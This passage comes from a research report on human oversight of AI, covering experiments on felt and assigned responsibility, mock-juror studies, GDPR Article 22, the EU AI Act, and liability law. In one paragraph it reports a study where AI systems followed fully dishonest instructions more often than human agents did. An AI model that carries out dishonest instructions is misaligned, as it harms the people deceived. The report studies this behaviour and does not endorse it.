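| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |

The model predicted behaviour fairly well except in the last row, where students had nearly four times the influence of an ideal user. Much of this extra influence was harmful, because students trusted their own eyes too much and would have done better to ignore the rectangle and follow the signal.

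In a second experiment, 30 students with the hard version used a system so cautious that it flagged about two-thirds of the intact items as defective. They relied on it much less and scored 85 percent, compared with 43 percent when the system's weighting of errors matched theirs. So a person can gain influence simply because the system is poorly suited to their goals.

Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the students' average ratings of their contribution had a correlation of 0.94 with their actual scores, so they could tell when they were contributing more. This does not show that they knew how large their share was, because a 4 on a seven-point scale does not correspond to any particular percentage. The ratings also measured reliance, such as whether the student could have done as well without the system, rather than blame.

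Observers judged responsibility less accurately than the people doing the task. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), 30 students acted as inspectors in the hard version of the task while 30 others each watched one of them. The inspectors rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the less accurate system and 2.5 with the more accurate one. The observers' ratings of the inspectors fell only from 4.2 to 3.1. The observers could see that the second system was better, but they did not lower their ratings enough to reflect it. A manager who makes the same mistake will hold an employee responsible for outcomes that the system largely determined.

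### Feeling responsible with and without a choice

Knowing how much one contributed is different from feeling morally responsible. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people about their moral responsibility after they oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten flights. Thirty seconds into each flight, a sound signaled a problem such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

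A simulated AI system let some participants choose from all six actions, and greyed out all but four, two or one for others. On the first nine flights, it left the right action available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a bad outcome before answering the questions.

Participants with only one selectable action felt less responsible for the drone crash than those in each of the other groups. They also felt that they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Those with two, four or six actions did not detectably differ in how responsible they felt. Restricting the choice of actions improved accuracy only for people with a single action, who could hardly choose wrongly.

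Nobody in any group could have prevented the final crash. People with several options felt more responsible because they seemed to have had a choice, not because they had more control over the outcome. This makes felt responsibility weak evidence of real control. A designer could make people feel more responsible by adding a second button that does nothing useful, and Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". Participants with one action could technically reject it, but people in all groups rejected all the available actions in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not solve the problem.

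It is less clear whether participants who felt less responsible passed that responsibility on to the AI. Faas and colleagues report in their summary that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change, but their test found a significant difference between the group with one action and the group with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ.

Sharing a decision with a machine does not by itself seem to make people feel less responsible. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) used a version of the dictator game, in which one side decides how to divide money and the other has no say. Either two people or a person and a machine made the decision together. Kirchkamp and Strobel found no difference between the two cases in how responsible or guilty people felt.

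A person's position in a chain of command can affect how responsible they feel more than whether a human or a robot carries out the order. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022), participants who gave orders that affected another person felt 82 percent responsible when a robot carried them out and 81 percent when a human did. As intermediaries between a commander and a human agent, they felt 56 percent responsible. A loan officer who passes an AI system's recommendation on to the applicant may be more like an intermediary than a commander.

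Vague orders may also make it easier to behave badly. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so lying was profitable. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting to a machine by setting its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in five were honest. People who had to write explicit rules for the machine cheated less than those who set a goal. When people gave instructions in ordinary language, AI systems were much more likely than human agents to follow fully dishonest instructions.

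These results describe behaviour and do not show that the people who cheated felt less responsible. A plausible explanation for the cheating is that a vague goal lets someone profit from a lie without asking for it. A bank manager could likewise tell an AI agent to maximise approvals without mentioning inflated incomes, whereas the officer who writes out a rule for seasonal earnings has to think about what the rule does.

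### How others divide the blame

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, studied blame in a lending office like the one in this report's example. Across four studies, 1,801 participants read about a team that processed loans, made up of either two people or a person and an AI system. In the scenario, an investigation found that the team had done something wrong but did not establish which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100, where higher numbers assigned more to the human member or, in the all-human team, to one of the two people.

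| Study | Person rated | What went wrong | Teamed with AI | Teamed with a person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The participant | Discrimination | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | An employee | Falsified finances | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2 | An employee | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | The participant | Unaffordable loans | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 | The participant | Discrimination | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |
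| 4 | An employee, Jo | Discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |

The person was assigned 7 to 13 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI system. (One of the researchers' tables gives the largest difference as 14 points, but the averages in their text differ by 13.) This held even when participants judged themselves, although they gave themselves about nine points less than they gave Jo. The result is evidence against the worry that AI will leave a responsibility gap, at least in how people assign responsibility.

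The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the slider did not let participants blame the bank that set up the team or the company that sold the software. Any responsibility they did not give to the AI went to the employee. In the first study, they gave the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility, and the difference arose because they gave a human colleague even more. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, so they had more freedom to choose among analyses after seeing the data. Chance is unlikely to explain the consistent results across six comparisons, but all six used imagined errors in the same line of work.

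Nyilasy and colleagues think people give the human more responsibility because the AI seems less free to act on its own. In the second study, participants also rated how autonomous each member was, and these ratings accounted statistically for 5.3 points of an average 12.2-point effect. This gives the explanation some support, but participants rated autonomy just after responsibility and on a similar slider, which may have led them to give matching answers. In other studies, neither the AI's apparent mental abilities nor a threat to the participant's self-worth explained the effect.

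In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) had participants rate each party separately, so blaming one did not require excusing the other. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a main driver and a backup driver shared control. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In some stories, only the backup made a mistake, by overriding a safe course and steering into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver stayed on a deadly course and the backup failed to step in, so both were at fault.

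When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more, whether it was a person or a machine. When both had made mistakes, participants in the first two studies blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. This was partly because they blamed a machine less when the other driver was a person. They gave a machine that was the main driver a blame rating of 57 when its backup was a human and 68 when its backup was another machine, although it had done the same thing in both cases.

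The difference may be much smaller in the general public. When Awad and colleagues presented the crashes as realistic newspaper articles, the human's rating was 10.7 points higher in a study of 375 people, but only 2.6 points higher in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Nyilasy and colleagues recruited participants from an online panel, so their effect could also shrink in a representative sample.

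People may blame a driver even when they recognise how little the driver could do, which puts the driver in a moral crumple zone. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants rated the responsibility of a driver, an automated car and its manufacturer, each from 0 to 100, and judged whether the driver could have taken control successfully. They recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most.

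### Mock jurors and the radiologist who disagreed

Experiments with mock jurors come closer to how courts assign blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants, who blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if an AI system had found it. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, said this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had missed the abnormality without using AI. According to Penn State, jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when the radiologist and the AI had agreed than when they had disagreed. Jurors also saw the radiologist as less liable when told the AI's error rates, perhaps because radiologists have good reason to dismiss some alerts from a system that often raises false alarms.

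Radiologists have a reason to follow the AI if they are more likely to lose a lawsuit over a mistaken override than over a mistake they shared with the AI. A cautious radiologist will then override the AI only when much more than 50 percent sure that it is wrong. Radiologists who protect themselves this way will fail to make some of the correct overrides that the pair needs to outperform the AI alone.

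The way a radiologist works may also affect the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a hypothetical malpractice case in which the radiologist reached the wrong conclusion. Nearly 75 percent found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist reviewed the scan once, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist reviewed it twice, although the patient was no better off in the second version. Participants may have taken the second review as a sign of diligence. A hospital that introduced it only to reduce lawsuits would pay for extra reading time without knowing whether it caught more cancers.

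Real jurors cannot assign a share of fault to an AI system, because it is not a legal person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested who jurors blame instead. The researchers gave 199 mock jurors cases involving generative AI, including a fake kidnapping in which scammers cloned a voice from the victim's TikTok videos. At first, jurors could divide fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI, and 36 percent of them gave some to the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again.

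In 27 to 73 percent of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user instead of the company. Where a victim's own fault reduces their compensation, someone with $100,000 in losses receives $10,000 less for every ten percentage points of fault that a juror moves from the AI to them.

### Whether perceived choice explains the results

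Working with AI made people feel less responsible in some drone conditions and more responsible in the lending scenarios, and it made no detectable difference in the dictator game. The first two results are compatible because the researchers changed different things. Faas and colleagues removed the person's options, while Nyilasy and colleagues replaced a human colleague with a partner that seemed less free. In both experiments, people felt more responsible when they seemed to have more choice, whether compared with other participants or with their partner.

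Other findings also fit the explanation that people usually blame machines less because machines seem constrained. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021) reports that people held a supervisor more responsible when the AI was supervised than when it was completely autonomous. In *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a person and a machine both acted autonomously. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and in the first two of the three studies it made no difference whether that was the person or the machine. If the explanation is right, people should stop being more lenient towards a machine when it seems free to choose.

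However, perceived choice does not explain every result. The radiologist was equally free to report the abnormality whether or not the AI had found it, but the AI's alert changed what the radiologist had reason to know, which is a separate condition for blame. Perceived choice also does not explain why participants blamed the driver in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. They may have done so because they thought that watching the road was the driver's job. The dictator game, in which people made a decision instead of imagining one, gave no evidence that a machine partner makes people feel more responsible.

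A better test would vary the person's options and the kind of partner in the same experiment, then ask both participants and outside observers who was responsible. It could include a loan officer whose only option is to approve the AI's recommendation. The drone results suggest that this officer would feel little responsibility, and the officer would score near zero on Douer and Meyer's measure if they almost always approved. But observers in Douer and Meyer's research didn't reduce the person's share of responsibility enough when the system was good, so people reading about the loan officer might still assign the officer a large share of the blame.

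## Laws that require a person in the decision

The law partly determines whether the bank needs a loan officer. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for overseeing AI systems in high-risk uses, including credit scoring. Some American states require a qualified person to make particular decisions, such as refusing to pay for medical treatment.

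### When a credit score already counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the GDPR is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still decide automatically if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then ask for human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. A bank that relies on one of these exceptions therefore needs an officer to step in only for applicants who ask.

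If no exception to Article 22 applies, a bank might try to avoid the article by having an employee make the final decision. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, limited this option in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the basis of this information, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA also said that lenders made the actual decisions.

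The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU also reasoned that the opposite ruling would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA, the credit agency that produced the score, would not have had to explain the logic behind it because SCHUFA would not have made the decision, and the lender could not have explained it because lenders generally did not have that information.

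The ruling does not ban credit scores, but an agency whose score plays this decisive role must qualify for one of the exceptions and provide the safeguards. The result depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so a bank whose officers often lend to people with low scores might fall outside the ruling.

How often people follow a score is an imperfect test of whether they are making the decision themselves, because a careful officer and a careless one can follow it equally often. Douer and Meyer's measure has the same limitation. European guidelines from 2018 add a more useful requirement, that the person reviewing a decision should consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change it.

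The EU may soon amend Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a rewording that would no longer frame the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups. Member states appeared to drop that change in their first draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). But a later draft, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would let a company treat an automated decision as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make it easier for a bank to involve an officer only when applicants ask. The amendment was not yet law on October 22, 2026, when White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Parliament still had to settle its own position.

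### Oversight duties in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two qualified people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

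Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

So a developer could provide a clear override button and a bank could train its officers to use it, but the bank could still allow them only forty seconds per file. Neither article sets a minimum review time or the number of errors an officer should catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection, since the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment misused the AI's advice even though they had studied its track record.

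These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. It came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives two new start dates for high-risk systems. The duties start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

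### American rules on insurance denials

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that judgment, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to personally review each denial made on those grounds, using independent medical judgment and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

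California's ban on decisions by software does not cover approvals, so an insurer can let software approve the easy requests and pass possible denials to a doctor, which is a form of deferral. Under the law, whether a case needs a person depends on the harm a mistake could do to the patient, not on whether the doctor is more accurate than the software.

A doctor can sign the denial of an insurance claim without really reviewing the claim. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that its software was a simple sorting tool and that patients had already received the treatment. A rule that lists what the doctor must consider makes such reviews harder to defend, but a regulator still has to find out whether the doctor considered everything on the list.

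### Whether oversight rules protect people

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules like these depend on abilities that people lack. Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed officials' freedom to depart from the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that the vast majority of research shows people cannot reliably do what any of these approaches requires.

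Green thinks such rules can also make things worse, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when the algorithm fails. Green would instead require the agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that it improves human decisions and that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

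The evidence on overseers is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. In Campagner and colleagues' data, clinicians' overrides were mostly correct in some studies and mostly mistaken in others. This variation is a good reason to require evidence about each arrangement. But Green's proposal would require evidence only when an algorithm is used, so officials working without one would not have to show that they decide well. If their decisions are poor, a slow process for approving algorithms could prolong the harm.

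Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, share Green's concern about adding people carelessly. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after a nickname for Fitts's list ("men are better at, machines are better at"). Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and overlook the new problems the combination creates. But Crootof and colleagues point out that a person may be there for reasons other than correcting errors, such as treating someone with dignity, justifying a decision, slowing a process down or accepting liability.

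Each purpose requires something different of the loan officer. To treat an applicant with dignity, the officer might have to listen to them before deciding. To justify a refusal, the officer has to know the real reasons for it, which a score alone does not provide. An officer who is there to be liable needs no particular skill, but does need control over the decision. Otherwise the law has created a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for what a system did. If the legislature does not state its purpose, the bank can choose the least demanding version, which may be a signature.

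A person can also take part by hearing appeals. Cohen, Babic and Gerke (2023), in *How AI can Learn from the Law*, propose that algorithms decide first and human experts review only the decisions that people appeal. The experts could then spend more time on each case. This suits loan refusals better than cancer screening, because an applicant knows about the refusal, while a woman whose cancer the software missed doesn't know there is an error to appeal. Even with loans, the experts would miss many wrongly refused applicants, who may not know they can appeal or may lack the time.

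### What effective oversight requires

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They consider each condition necessary and the four together sufficient, although how much power or knowledge a person needs depends on the setting. The table applies the conditions to the loan office and compares them with the AI Act.

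| Condition | The loan officer | Closest duty in the AI Act | A possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can change or stop a decision | Ability to override; authority | Do overrides take effect? |
| Epistemic access | Knows enough about the file, the system and the effects of stepping in | Ability to interpret output; training | Does the officer notice planted errors? |
| Self-control | Is alert and can act on their own judgment | Awareness of automation bias; support | Do results hold up late in a shift? |
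| Fitting intentions | Wants to catch errors, not just clear the queue | None directly | Do bonuses reward speed alone? |

The first three conditions resemble the usual ones for moral responsibility, but the fourth makes being effective different from being open to blame. An officer who could catch errors but does not bother is ineffective and may deserve blame. If an officer's overrides have no effect on the system, the officer is just as ineffective but does not deserve blame for the errors that get through.

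A bank can influence people's intentions but cannot guarantee that they are good. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of jobs and screens, and suggests that satisfying, motivating work could make people more likely to want to do it well.

Testing compliance is harder than listing the conditions. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), Langer, Lazar and Baum contrast checklists, which take few resources but may not show whether oversight works, with experiments, which take more and are specific to one setting. An inspector can easily confirm that a bank has trained its officers and installed an override button. To find out whether the officers catch errors, the inspector might plant 20 wrong recommendations among ordinary files. If the officers caught 16, their true rate could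 plausibly be from 58 to 92 percent. With 200 planted errors and 160 caught, the range would narrow to between 74 and 85 percent, but the bank might have to repeat the test after each major update to the system. The inspector would also need a pass mark, and the AI Act does not give one.

### How much the person can change

Inspectors could also check how much a person's answers affect the result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies human-AI arrangements by treating the person as an "oracle", a term from the theory of computation for an outside source that a program can consult. It counts a question to the person as real only if different answers, other than stopping the program, could lead to different results.

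| Arrangement | Real questions to the person | In the loan office |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The officer can only accept the system's offer or stop it |
| Endpoint action | One, whose answer is the result | The officer chooses one of three loans |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit fixed in advance | The system asks how to treat a missing credit history, continues from the answer and asks again |

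In computing terms, the second arrangement is a many-one reduction, in which the program asks the oracle one question and outputs the answer. The third is a Turing reduction, in which the program can query the oracle repeatedly and use each answer in its next step. With the same oracle, a program can solve more problems by Turing reduction. Chiodo and colleagues therefore argue that involved interaction has the most potential to bring in human knowledge and values. They want the law to require at least an endpoint action in high-stakes decisions, and ideally involved interaction.

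The researchers acknowledge that their mathematics ignores human limits. Mathematically, asking an officer 20 yes-or-no questions is nearly equivalent to asking for one choice from 1,048,576 combinations, but no officer could use a list that long. More interaction also does not guarantee better oversight. When Anthropic's programming agent repeatedly asked testers for approval, most of them let a dangerous command through. The case for involved interaction is therefore theoretical and still needs to be tested in experiments.

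It can also be hard to tell which arrangement a company has. An auditor can easily see that a system consults a person, but may find it harder to tell whether the system needs the person's answer or uses it. Chiodo and colleagues class the safety driver in the Tempe crash as a trivial monitor, although she could have changed the outcome by steering or braking.

The classification helps show when blaming the person would be scapegoating. An officer who sees only a finished score cannot know that the system misread a pay slip, so blaming the officer for that error would be unfair. A person who takes the final action may also depend on a process that somebody else designed badly. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, where an alarm system (not an AI) alerted an employee on his third day in the job. The alert did not give the fire's exact location, and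 a guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

Involved interaction makes blame harder to assign, because the person's answers change what the system does next and the system's questions affect how the person sees the case. Chiodo and colleagues oppose holding the person solely liable in any of the three arrangements, except perhaps for deliberate or seriously negligent conduct. They suggest that courts could learn from British cases about workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, who could not prove which employer had exposed them to the fatal fibres. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament soon changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could recover full damages from one employer, who could then seek contributions from the others.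 Parliament's rule protects victims better when one of the parties cannot pay, as is often true of an individual operator.

### Liability for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, also explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. Free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to update their national laws to comply.

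An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes this too hard to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. A court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once the AI Act's design duties apply, a patient might use this rule against a developer whose system made proper oversight impossible. Makers also remain liable for defects caused by their updates or by their failure to supply updates needed for safety.

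The most important EU rule for human-AI teams is that a maker cannot reduce what it owes a victim by showing that someone else also contributed to the harm. If defective software clears a mammogram and a careless radiologist approves the result, the patient can claim full compensation from the software's maker. National law determines whether the maker can recover part of it from the radiologist or the hospital. The Florida jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put the victims' losses at $129 million, excluding punitive damages, but made Tesla responsible for only a third of them. Under the EU rule, the driver's share would not have reduced Tesla's liability to the victims. A driver injured through their own carelessness could still receive less, or nothing.

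The directive does not cover careless use of software that works properly. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025, so claims against a hospital or bank for misusing a system still depend largely on national law. The product rules cover injury, damage to property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. Someone wrongly refused a loan because of defective software therefore cannot use them, and would have to show, for example, unlawful discrimination or a breach of the GDPR that caused them harm.
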